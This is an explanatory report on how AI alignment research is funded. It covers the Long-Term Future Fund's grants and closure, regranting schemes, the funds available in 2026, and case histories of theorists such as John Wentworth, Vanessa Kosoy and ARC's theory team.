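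The median applicant to the Long Term Future Fund waited 29 days for a response in the 16 months to April 2023. Waits grew when the fund ran short of money that year and put about 40% of the grants it wanted to make on hold. One applicant wrote in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had received no reply after four months and two emails.

The fund had no renewal process. EA Funds told applicants that it would consider longer commitments but typically made one-off decisions, so researchers who wanted to continue had to apply again. Because the managers had little time to follow up on grants, they usually looked closely at what a grant had produced when the researcher reapplied. Logan Smith, who studied the inner workings of language models, received $40,000 every six months for two years by reapplying.

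### A six-month grant and a Hughes appointment

The fund's six-month grants, often worth $40,000 to $50,000, differed from a Howard Hughes appointment in almost every way. Anyone with a plan and some evidence of skill could win one, and grantees usually received no feedback except the decision on their next application.

One HHMI investigator appointment costs about $11 million, as much as 275 grants of $40,000, so the fund could try out far more people. But its grantees had less security: HHMI supports investigators for two years after a failed review, while the fund guaranteed nothing to a grantee whose next application it refused. Five unbroken years of funding would take a first grant and nine successful reapplications. NIGMS renewed 86% of its MIRA grants, each of which provides five years of funding from a single decision. Even if the fund's grantees had the same chance at each reapplication,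 their chance of succeeding all nine times would be about one in four (0.86⁹ ≈ 0.26).

The outcome also depended on how much money the fund had. Its threshold score was 2.0 until November 2022, when money for this kind of work became scarcer after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. The threshold then rose to 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9. An application that scored 2.3 would have succeeded in October 2022 but failed that December. The fund accepted 37% of applications in the 16 months to April 2023 and 19% in the following 11 months. A researcher with good results could therefore lose support because the fund had less money.

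Poor results seem to have counted against people as well. The Long-Term Future Fund published invented grants, blended from real applications, to show donors what it could fund at several levels of fundraising. A year's stipend of $55,000 for a highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science ranked near the top. An $85,000 stipend for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had led to little, and who now wanted to work on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, would have been funded only if the fund raised one and a half times its target. The two differ in more than their history, so this is only weak evidence, but Manso's model would predict it of a funder that decides afresh each time.

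The grants most resembled an investigator award in the freedom they gave researchers, though charity law limited that freedom. In late 2021 the fund's managers wanted to give the alignment theorist John Wentworth $50,000 for six months of general research, and someone else $60,000 for independent study and a few projects. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues write in *December 2021* that they passed both grants to a private donor, because general research might fall outside what a charity can fund and the public benefit of independent study is hard to prove. The fund planned to make grants like Wentworth's itself in future, but unconditional awards to individuals, which the MacArthur Foundation makes routinely, were legally awkward for a small charity.

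### Why the fund closed

The fund had almost stopped paying individuals before it closed. *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* (Nicole S and calebp, 2025) announced that EA Funds would process no new grants for two months while it changed its legal home. Afterwards, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, the fund gave priority to registered charities "for operational reasons" and asked individuals to expect a longer wait. It made only 20 grants in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online grants platform.

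In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, gives the managers' reasons for leaving, though he warns that his colleagues may not share all of them. One legal reason was that grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. These were often the grants he was most excited about, and he was ruling things out to suit the charity's operations. He thinks the charity's caution is reasonable, but he did not want to work under it.

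Parikh's other main reason is that he thinks full-time grantmakers seldom develop "deep" models of a field, because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. Without such models, they find it hard to back promising ideas that others overlook or look down on, and to change course when the field changes. The fund had therefore relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of the week doing research or running organisations. But processing hundreds of small grants needs dedicated staff, so this arrangement made the fund slow.

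Parikh's argument is plausible, and the ARPA agencies seem to agree, since they hire researchers as managers for terms of three to five years. But that doesn't show that part-time managers judged well. Habryka recommended $100,000 for another theorist, Vanessa Kosoy, while admitting that he had engaged little with her central work and relied on references. A busy outsider may have the least chance of forming a deep view in technical theory.

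Parikh also says that the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that many new funders had arrived since 2017. He does not say that the grants had failed. The managers closed the fund instead of handing over its name because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that new staff would have to build their own. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

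### What the grantees achieved

The most systematic public review of the fund is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which covers 23 grants from two early rounds. Sempere checked whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose or something about as valuable. He did this at least two years after each grant, by searching Google and two online forums where people in the field publish. He left out five other grants because of conflicts of interest.

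| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30% to 40%, slightly lower than the figures in his own table. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they account for 41% of the money. If all six grants with obscure results had also succeeded, the success rate would be 74%. When he followed up, he found that some people with no visible results had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the true rate is probably between 48% and 74%.

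The success rate is weak evidence of the grants' value. One of the two evaluations Sempere published concerns Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere counts this as better than expected but adds that nobody knows whether the videos produce researchers or donors. For a paper on the stop button, even view counts aren't a useful measure.

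His most useful finding is that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed went on to do significantly better. He thinks this suggests a pattern in which people work for free, show they can do the work, and then get paid. Choosing people this way is sensible, but it puts the risk back on the researcher, as a prize does, and favours those with savings. Most individuals with a research direction did visibly well, while those who did badly seemed to have vaguer plans. However, a reviewer who knows a plan failed may find it vaguer for that reason.

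In a quicker check of about 18 early-career grant recipients, at least 14 were doing clearly relevant work. This suggests that the grants left few people without such work, though people who win grants in a competitive field are the most likely to stay in it anyway.

The fund's favourite example shows how hard it is to judge even published work. Logan Smith and his collaborators used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate parts, and found very interpretable parts in language models. The AI company Anthropic published similar research at about the same time. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, called this line of work, including the independent researchers' part, some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field who read a draft strongly disagreed, saying that only Anthropic's paper had enough evidence to be worth building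 on. Zhang found this plausible but wrote that he lacked the expertise to decide.

No published review compares grantees with people the fund turned down, although the fund had nearly ideal data for this. It scored applications numerically, most precisely near the threshold for funding, and the threshold then moved because of money, not the applicants. Researchers could compare people who scored between 2.0 and 2.5 and received grants before November 2022 with people who scored in that range afterwards and did not. Bol and his colleagues learned a lot about Dutch scientists from a similar comparison. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it, according to the organisation's *Effective Altruism Funds*. It assessed the grantmakers and did not measure the effects of their grants.

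### Regranting and Joseph Bloom

Regranting gives an individual a budget to make grants without asking a committee. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety since 2023. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 people had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026, an average of about $15,400 per grant. Most regrantors work in the field, and they publish what they give and often why.

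In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 for six months' research on decision transformers, a kind of neural network that chooses actions. In July two regrantors, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, gave him $25,000, which paid for six more months. In that time he released SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, which applies them to one of DeepMind's open models. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Manifund.

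Manifund presents its grant to Bloom as one of its early successes and does not mention his first stipend. By its account, he had already worked independently for six months when the regrant came, so the Long-Term Future Fund had probably paid for the work that made him worth backing. But by the time of the regrant, the fund had less than $1 million in reserves and was holding back grants it wanted to make. If Bloom had depended on it for a second stipend, he might have waited for months or left for a job. A regrantor who knew his work could simply pay him. The two grants also let him move from decision transformers to tools for interpreting language models, and neither funder seems to have minded.

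The example comes from a list of successes that Manifund chose while raising money, so it shows what regranting can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. The list opens with a 2023 grant of $143,000 to Timaeus, then a new research organisation, which later merged with another that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety. Manifund treats the grant like an investor's stake and calculates that it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. This is a strange way to value research, because a second funder's money is a cost and shows only that the second funder agreed with the first.

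Manifund makes a more persuasive general case, that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that a foundation would miss. A funder can also add regrantors faster than it can hire and train staff, and can give larger budgets to those who choose well. This partly answers Parikh's worry about grantmakers who lose touch with the work. But the scheme does little for people no regrantor knows, and the money doesn't necessarily go to individuals. In the 2025 cycle, eight projects, most of them by organisations or teams, received more than half of the $2 million.

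The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, runs a larger scheme of the same kind. According to Manifund, about 40 people there each control a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants between the main rounds.

### The funds of 2026

A researcher who would once have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund can now apply to several places. The details in the table come mostly from Manifund and were current at the start of November 2026.

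| Fund | Money | Who decides | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Grants usually below $150,000 | A full-time head, with advisers | Six to eight weeks, currently longer |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million expected in the first round | Several donors, advised by 15 part-time evaluators | About two months in the first round |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | BlueDot | Five days on average |
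| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 as a rule | BlueDot | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years | A foundation with four listed staff | First response promised within 21 days |
| ILIAD | Not published | ILIAD | Not published |

The Transformative AI Fund is the direct successor, with a full-time head and a seed grant of about $1 million. It accepts applications from individuals, but its case to donors focuses on organisations. EA Funds expects AI companies' wealth to greatly increase philanthropy, and cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion in extra giving a year. Spending that much requires organisations that can hire people and run projects, and the field has few. Courses and fellowships already find and train people, but there is much less help for starting an organisation. Most would-be founders weigh months of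 uncertain fundraising against a safe job, so a first grant of $25,000 may decide whether they try.

The argument is strong if the problem is how to spend billions well, because a theorist who needs $80,000 a year can use very little of that money. But a funder with $1 million needs to find good ideas cheaply, so a theorist's low funding needs are an advantage. EA Funds uses "tolerant of failure" to mean that most grants will achieve little and a few will make up for the rest. It tolerates failure across its portfolio, but it does not promise in its plans to give any one researcher the continued support that matters in Manso's model.

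Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, keeps the part-time judges but drops the single fund. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both like a theorist who needs $60,000, they pay $40,000 and $20,000. Applicants don't need charitable status, and one form reaches every donor. The platform has also imported proposals from other funders' past applicants. Habryka hopes for monthly rounds.

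The evaluators include Parikh, Habryka and several well-known alignment theorists, so a proposal on the stop button would at least reach readers who know the problem. The evaluators also know one another and many of the applicants. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it would spend much of its last money here, a commenter pointed out that in so small a field, some of it was bound to go to friends and former colleagues. Neither Lightcone Commons nor the Transformative AI Fund had published a list of its grants by the start of November, so it is too early to judge either.

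BlueDot Impact, which began as an AI safety training organisation, has gone furthest in making grants quickly. A Rapid Grant application takes about 15 minutes. By November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all in 2026, so it made more grants in ten months than the Long-Term Future Fund did in nine years. They average about $7,200, which covers a small project or a few weeks' living costs. Career Transition Grants are closer to a salary, and in September Coefficient Giving handed over its own programme for people moving into the field to BlueDot. Those grants help people start full-time work, but don't settle who will fund them in the third year.

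The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September with a commitment of €50 million. It aims to fund people at any stage of their careers rather than set projects, and asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. Its wording is closer to that of an investigator award than anything else on the list. But its published terms leave out almost everything that made the Hughes award distinctive, including how long a person will be funded, what a renewal depends on and what happens after a poor start. Its topics run from loss of control over AI to cybersecurity and international agreements, and its earlier grantees are organisations.

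ILIAD has the narrowest remit and the one best suited to theorists. It aims to raise the scientific standard of foundational alignment work, and its open call includes people outside the usual academic paths. It may also give research advice, introduce collaborators and help develop a plan, which would provide the feedback that small grants usually lack.

Grants are still hard to get, even though there are more funds. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a project under Manifund, gave away $1 million. It received 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and it could fund 33.

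### Working alone as a career

The grantmakers have often argued about whether independent research is a good way to spend several years. One argument for it is its flexibility, since a grantee can drop a bad idea without asking a supervisor and can work on something that a university would not reward. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's biosecurity grants went to someone whose findings might have been dangerous to publish. According to Zhang and colleagues, an academic under pressure to publish would have found it hard to do the work discreetly. A theorist whose question doesn't fit any journal would face a milder form of the same difficulty in academia.

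Independent work can also be a trial before a job. Bloom went to a government institute, and Zhang believes that Anthropic hired some of the fund's other grantees. These examples are better evidence for short grants than for independence, since the grantees stopped working independently when they found something better.

The fund's managers described the drawbacks of these grants in their own reports. Grantees lack health insurance, an office and administrative help, and they have less security than employees. Habryka feared that some applicants wanted a grant because nobody would check on them. One manager described independent research as a trap for certain people, who waste their abilities and have a bad time, and so thought these grants needed particular care. The fund still paid for more independent researchers than almost anyone else did.

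A critic replied that a doctorate, the usual alternative, can also waste someone's talent and make them miserable, and that it takes five to ten times as long. The critic argued that a funder that hesitates over a six-month grant should hesitate far more over a PhD. The manager did not think the risk grows in proportion to the time, because many people leave a PhD that isn't working. But he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, and believed that the fund had supported many more independent researchers than students. Neither side had data on how similar people fared on each path. The comparison also leaves out the regular criticism that a good supervisor gives a doctoral student.

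The critic suggested that funders tell grantees they may stop at any time and return the rest of the money. The fund had apparently done this in a few cases. It would make a bad choice easier to undo, but grantees who return the money lose their income, so those without another job have a strong reason to continue until the grant runs out. Letting people keep a month or two of pay after they stop would cost a funder a few thousand dollars each time.

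## Case histories of funded alignment theorists

A few alignment theorists have lived on grants long enough for an outsider to follow them from the first payment to the results. John Wentworth's case is the best documented. Vanessa Kosoy and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) work on different mathematics under different terms. Adam Shimi left independent research, and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is only starting in the field.

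These case histories show how the terms of a grant worked in practice and how much experts agreed about the results. They cannot give a success rate, because all the theorists in them won funding and published under their own names, while theorists who got six months' pay, found nothing and took another job seldom leave a public record. They also cannot show what the money caused, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it.

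### John Wentworth's open-ended grants

Wentworth studies natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) explains why this might matter for alignment. He wants to understand abstraction well enough to recognise the concepts inside an AI system, look among them for a good goal, and point the system's own search for solutions at that goal.

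The Long-Term Future Fund had already paid Wentworth for narrower work when he asked for six months' salary for general research in 2021. Evan Hubinger, the fund manager who evaluated the request, wrote that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him, and he was excited to fund open-ended research by someone with Wentworth's experience. A private donor paid Wentworth the $50,000 because the fund worried about the limits of charity law. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund also gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 in the same round for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka, another manager, knew little about Eziz but thought that having more people work with Wentworth was a good bet. Both payments, $95,000 in total, were therefore based largely on the managers' opinion of Wentworth.

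By 2025 Wentworth's support came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In that year's round, twelve evaluators each estimated how much good successive amounts of money would do for each applicant, and Jaan Tallinn, the donor, estimated how far to trust each evaluator. Some applicants had already received one of the fund's quick grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists four awards to theorists or their groups.

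| Recipient | Total recommended | Quick grant included in the total | Charity receiving the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ashgro, half each |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell, Wentworth's collaborator | $230,000 | $130,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, Kosoy's group | $140,000 | $50,000 | Ashgro |

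The stated purpose of all four awards is "general support", which makes them more like investigator awards than project grants. They are much less secure than investigator awards, however, because the announcement includes no commitment to funding for the following year. The four total $1.22 million, less than 4% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in that round.

### When two minds must share a concept

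Wentworth's main results since 2023 concern what he calls natural latents. A latent is a variable, such as the bias of a coin, that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent as a variable with two properties, redundancy and mediation. Suppose Ann and Ben look at the same traffic light, and each writes down its colour and the result of their own coin toss. The colour is redundant because a reader can learn it from either notebook. It mediates between the notebooks because, once a reader knows the colour, one notebook doesn't help predict the rest of the other.

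Suppose one reader explains the two notebooks by the colour alone, and a second explains them by the colour and the result of Ann's toss. Both readers make the same predictions, and both explanations satisfy mediation. The second reader can work out the first reader's variable from her own, but the first can't work out the second's, because the colour doesn't reveal the result of Ann's toss.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If two readers make the same predictions, and one reader's variable is a natural latent while the other's satisfies mediation, then the second reader's variable determines the first's. This is because everything the notebooks have in common, including the colour, must pass through the mediating variable.

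The proof of the converse is just as short. The second reader can use the whole of Ann's notebook as her explanatory variable, because once she knows what is in it, she learns nothing more about Ben's by looking at it again. She could also use the whole of Ben's. A variable that she can translate whichever notebook she uses must be readable from either one alone, so it must be redundant. Only natural latents therefore come with this guarantee.

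Exact cases are rare, and the theorems allow for error, measured by the uncertainty that remains about one variable after seeing another. One of the paper's examples is a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches have the same majority, heads or tails, about 98% of the time. The majority is then almost redundant, so by the theorem the bias must almost determine it.

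In the example of the factory program with the stop button, the theorem implies that if "the button works" is a natural latent of the factory, then a program that predicts the factory as well as its designers do, and explains it completely, must contain information from which the designers could recover that concept. The theorem doesn't show where in the program to find the concept or how to make it one of the program's goals. It also assumes that the program and the designers make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and some situations contain no natural latent.

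### A proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell had been using two definitions. In the deterministic one, either notebook alone is enough to determine the latent's value. The stochastic one requires only that, after reading one notebook, a reader learns nothing more about the latent from the other. Researchers can test data for the stochastic kind fairly easily, while the deterministic kind gives them something definite to compute. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic latent exists, at least approximately, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof and spent most of four months on the problem themselves.

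*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", presented a proof of the claim in its title. The theorists said they expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents, but one step turned out to be invalid, and they could not repair it. A related argument, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, worked only with a different measure of error, and they were unsure whether to adopt that measure everywhere. They published a new proof on 11 August 2026, about a year after the first.

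The theorem includes a constant that limits how much worse the deterministic approximation can be than the stochastic one. Other contributors then reduced this constant from several hundred to below 7 over a series of revisions, one of them with help from Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and checked the final version in the proof language Lean.

A panel that reviewed this work in early 2026 would have found that its central result had collapsed, and an ARPA-style director would probably have rated it red or yellow. Six months later the same line of work had a stronger result. General support let Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to the problem while they worked mainly on finding the next step in the theory, which had become their focus during 2025. Wentworth described that search as "wide open, very exploratory". He could name some of the remaining questions, such as why natural latents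 help to pick out the variables in a physical law but reveal little about the law itself. But he could hardly have agreed to a milestone, because he didn't know what an answer would look like.

### How others judged the work

Computer-checked proofs settle whether the theorem is true, but not whether natural latents are the right idea for alignment, and experts have disagreed about that throughout. In 2021 Habryka called Wentworth's research some of the most promising in the field. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on alignment theory, published a review in March 2023 that is listed in LessWrong's *natural abstraction* index. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a rare willingness to attack the whole problem, but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming whenever he looked at them closely.

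Opinions still differed after the later results. One reader, who had stopped following the details in mid-2024, commented under Wentworth's 2025 update that the theory rested on too few examples and lumped together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". The reader also doubted that an AI would naturally form concepts like love or humour, which may depend on how human minds are built. Another theorist was impressed by a proof that carries natural latents over from probability theory to algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. This theorist thought the proof made the idea less likely to be a by-product of one mathematical formalism.

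These judgements came from people who had read the work, so a funder would have had to decide whose taste to trust, and better-informed reviewers would not have settled the matter. Soares was one of the six Main Track evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, and that track supplied $108,000 of the $258,000 for Wentworth. The fund publishes each track's total but not each evaluator's figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether Soares had changed his mind or the other five outweighed him. A scheme that averages opinions can support a theorist whom one judge rates poorly, but a panel seeking consensus probably would not.

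### A withdrawn recommendation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) again recommended Wentworth for funding in its 2026 main round. It announced the results on 30 September and publicly withdrew the recommendation on 3 October. Manifund quotes SFF as saying it had become aware of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund had already paid a quick grant, but the round's donors, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, would not pay the remainder of the recommended sum. Manifund does not identify the statements or report a reply from Wentworth.

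The stated reason had nothing to do with the research, and the new proof was less than eight weeks old. This is a risk of funding a person. A donor who gives general support to one individual is associated with whatever that individual says and may come to regret it, so the individual depends on the donor's continued goodwill in matters unrelated to the work. A project grant held by a university carries some of the same risk, but the university can often propose another scientist to lead the project and usually keeps paying the first one's salary. Support for "research led by John Wentworth" cannot be transferred to anyone else.

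Wentworth had no equivalent of HHMI's two-year phase-out. A recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is not yet a grant, and the 2025 announcement had warned that some recommendations might never become grants for logistical reasons. He had already received the money from the quick grant, however. In 2025 the fund had also listed Lorell separately from Wentworth, so each collaborator had his own support.

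Manso's model concerns funders who drop people for poor early results, but a theorist who expects to lose support for any other reason also has fewer years for an untested idea to succeed.

### Vanessa Kosoy and the worst case

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda treats alignment as a branch of the mathematics of learning. Most guarantees in that field assume that the learner's initial hypotheses include the true description of the world. No machine can satisfy this assumption in the real world, because the world contains the machine and is far larger. Kosoy wants guarantees that hold without this assumption.

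With Alexander Appel, she developed an approach called infra-Bayesianism. A conventional learner assigns one probability to each outcome. An infra-Bayesian learner may keep a set of probabilities and choose the action whose worst case is best. Suppose a known method succeeds half the time, and the learner knows only that a new method succeeds between 30% and 90% of the time. An infra-Bayesian learner compares 50% with 30% and chooses the known method. A conventional learner who took the midpoint of the range would estimate 60% for the new method and choose that.

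In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved limits on the "regret" of such learners, the gap between what a learner achieves while learning and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the right set of probabilities from the start. The limits hold even when an adversary chooses the actual probabilities from that set in response to what the learner has done. The theorem belongs to ordinary learning theory, so specialists with no interest in alignment can check and use it. This is an advantage over natural latents, which have few readers outside the alignment field. The theorem does not settle how far the guarantees will apply to the AI systems companies build.

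Kosoy's funders relied on other people's judgement. Habryka had recommended her earlier grant largely on references. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000, which combined money from two tracks with money from the average of all the evaluators, and no single source gave more than $71,000. Few grantmakers can read this mathematics quickly, and a theorist whose argument takes months to follow is at a disadvantage with any funder that reads hundreds of applications a year. References and pooled opinions partly make up for this, but they favour people already known to someone respected.

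The laboratory is also a group, and a charity holds its money, so a donor can support the agenda without paying Kosoy personally. That makes it somewhat easier to hire colleagues, although $140,000 is not enough to employ many people.

### ARC's theory team after the prize

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021, and its theorists became widely known through their prize for eliciting latent knowledge. The team then turned to what it calls heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, in a form that a computer can check, without requiring a full proof. ARC's main example for eliciting latent knowledge was a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. If a computer had an explanation of why the cameras normally show the diamond, it might notice when the same picture appeared for a different reason, such as a photograph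 in front of the lens.

In 2025 Eric Neyman, one of the theorists, turned part of this hope into a precise conjecture about circuits that scramble strings of 0s and 1s reversibly. A circuit that turns 30 digits into 30 digits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. A random circuit has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of sending each of them to an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. A circuit with none is far too unlikely to be a coincidence, so something about its structure must be responsible.

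The conjecture is that a short explanation always exists in such cases. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that accepts some short piece of advice for every circuit with this property, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits. Because the checker may wrongly accept a few circuits, the explanation need not be a proof.

The team began with a story about a thief and a diamond. About three years later, it had a statement about circuits that a mathematician could prove or refute without knowing the story. Whether the statement captures the original worry is a matter of opinion. In 2025 David Matolcsi, who had studied the team's agenda closely, published a detailed account of the obstacles he thought it faced, including the difficulty of finding explanations even where they exist.

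ARC also ran experiments when they were relevant to its theory. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce an output so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never find it. Searching for inputs that trigger the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both outperformed sampling. The team could do this in months because ARC employed both theorists and people who could train and test models. An independent researcher on a six-month grant would have had to arrange that collaboration.

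ARC's second team, which tested what advanced models could do, grew quickly and became a separate non-profit, METR, in 2023. When FTX collapsed, ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant from the exchange's foundation. In 2024 Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Hilton took over. The theory programme continued without Christiano, whom many donors had presumably meant to back. Wentworth's and Kosoy's programmes have never had to continue without them, and would probably be less likely to survive.

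### Leaving independent research

Adam Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science, was doing independent conceptual research funded by a Long-Term Future Fund grant when he ran short of money. In 2021 the fund gave him another $17,355, which it described as "slack money". Hubinger called the top-up a very robustly good grant, because the fund liked Shimi's research and Shimi thought the money would help him do more of it. Most funders would find the top-up hard to justify on a form because it paid for no new work.

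The following year Shimi joined Conjecture, an AI company in London, where he ran a programme for people with unusual approaches to alignment. This ended his independent research within about a year of the top-up. By 2024 he had moved towards public advocacy and had co-written, with four others, a long argument that the race to build AI more capable than people could end in human extinction. Under a project grant, this would count as an unfinished project. A funder that had invested in Shimi could reasonably be pleased that he stayed in the field or disappointed that it lost a theorist, and "general support" gives no standard for choosing between the two.

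### An institute for a Fields medallist

Coefficient Giving has committed $10 million to an institute that the number theorist Tsimerman is establishing. It named the grant in a September 2026 post. Manifund counts the grant towards the foundation's spending on AI, although the foundation's public database omits it. Manifund's account does not cover the institute's research programme, how long the funding will last or what the foundation will check.

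The sum would pay for 38 awards the size of Wentworth's in 2025. The foundation also relied on different evidence. Wentworth's backers judged him by his earlier work on alignment, which experts rated very differently, whereas nobody disputes that a Fields medallist can do mathematics. That ability may not carry over to alignment, where the main difficulty may be finding the right statement to prove.

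The Fields medallists Borjas and Doran studied mostly changed subjects without a new budget. With $10 million, a medallist can hire people who already know the field and give some of them longer contracts than the small funds could. Whether Tsimerman's institute does this will depend on terms that Coefficient Giving can still set.

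## How far the evidence applies to alignment theory

When Coefficient Giving backed Tsimerman, it could at least be sure of his ability as a mathematician. Most of the evidence on funding people comes from biomedicine, where juries could similarly see who had already succeeded and where good ideas eventually worked in a cell or a mouse. Funders have less to go on when judging alignment theorists, and AI systems now prove theorems that used to take people years.

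### Choosing theorists without agreed hits

HHMI's jury in the 1990s looked for an influential paper that the nominee had written without a former mentor. Biologists could mostly agree on which papers were influential, because other laboratories adopted their methods. Few results in alignment theory have found much use outside the group that produced them. Wentworth's ideas impressed Habryka but underwhelmed Soares, though both had followed the field for years.

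In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how often safety researchers disagree. They asked ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of the ten scored each proposal, first alone and then after a discussion in pairs. Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same two proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and about 80% where that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

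These judges could pick out a few clear differences but could not rank the rest. A funder whose cut-off falls among proposals like these is in effect choosing at random without knowing it. Real applications may be easier to tell apart, since one model wrote all of these proposals and the judges had only about six minutes to read and score each one. But the proposals were for experiments, and theory is probably harder to judge.

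The researchers scored ideas, and they might have agreed more about people, since a person's record covers many ideas and should be a more reliable guide than a guess about the next one. That would favour Hughes-style selection, but only for theorists who have a record, and a list of papers has become weaker evidence of ability. AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help, according to Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want departments to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and joint work when they hire. A funder could do the same, but it would take many hours from the few people able to judge, and they would find it easiest to spend those hours on theorists they already know.

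### Time, money and a steady job

Theorists need little equipment, so one would expect them to value time more, relative to money, than biologists do. Myers and Tham found this pattern among professors, but those who drew more of their salary from grants leaned towards money, and an independent theorist usually draws her whole salary from grants. If she spreads $200,000 over four years instead of two, she has $50,000 a year for her salary and all other expenses. An extra year without extra money is a pay cut for her, so the professors' price of about $50,000 for an extra year is almost no guide to what she would accept.

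In the survey, longer grants also increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. Few theorists living on grants have a secure job, so longer grants may not make them more willing to take risks. But a five-year award could itself provide security, because an independent theorist isn't evaluated until it ends, while an untenured professor with a long grant still faces a tenure committee in two or three years. The survey did not test this, because every respondent already had a university post.

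Some theorists will also give up job security. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, though this is only one case, and a mathematician of his standing could presumably find another post.

Alignment theory may not stay cheap. In June 2026, Murfet and others from Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to launch Sequent, a non-profit now called Resolution. Its founders want to automate much of their research and expect this to require very large amounts of computing. Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million to Resolution, with another $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, 2026). The founders also warn that AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outside groups that lack good security. A theorist working from home could therefore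 have a generous salary and still lack the tools that theorists in an organisation use every day.

### What a proof settles

Manso's contract promises a large reward for late success, so it needs a funder who can recognise success. This has become easy for proofs. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of proof in Lean. Nobody has to read those lines, because a computer can check them and mathematicians have long agreed on what the hypothesis says.

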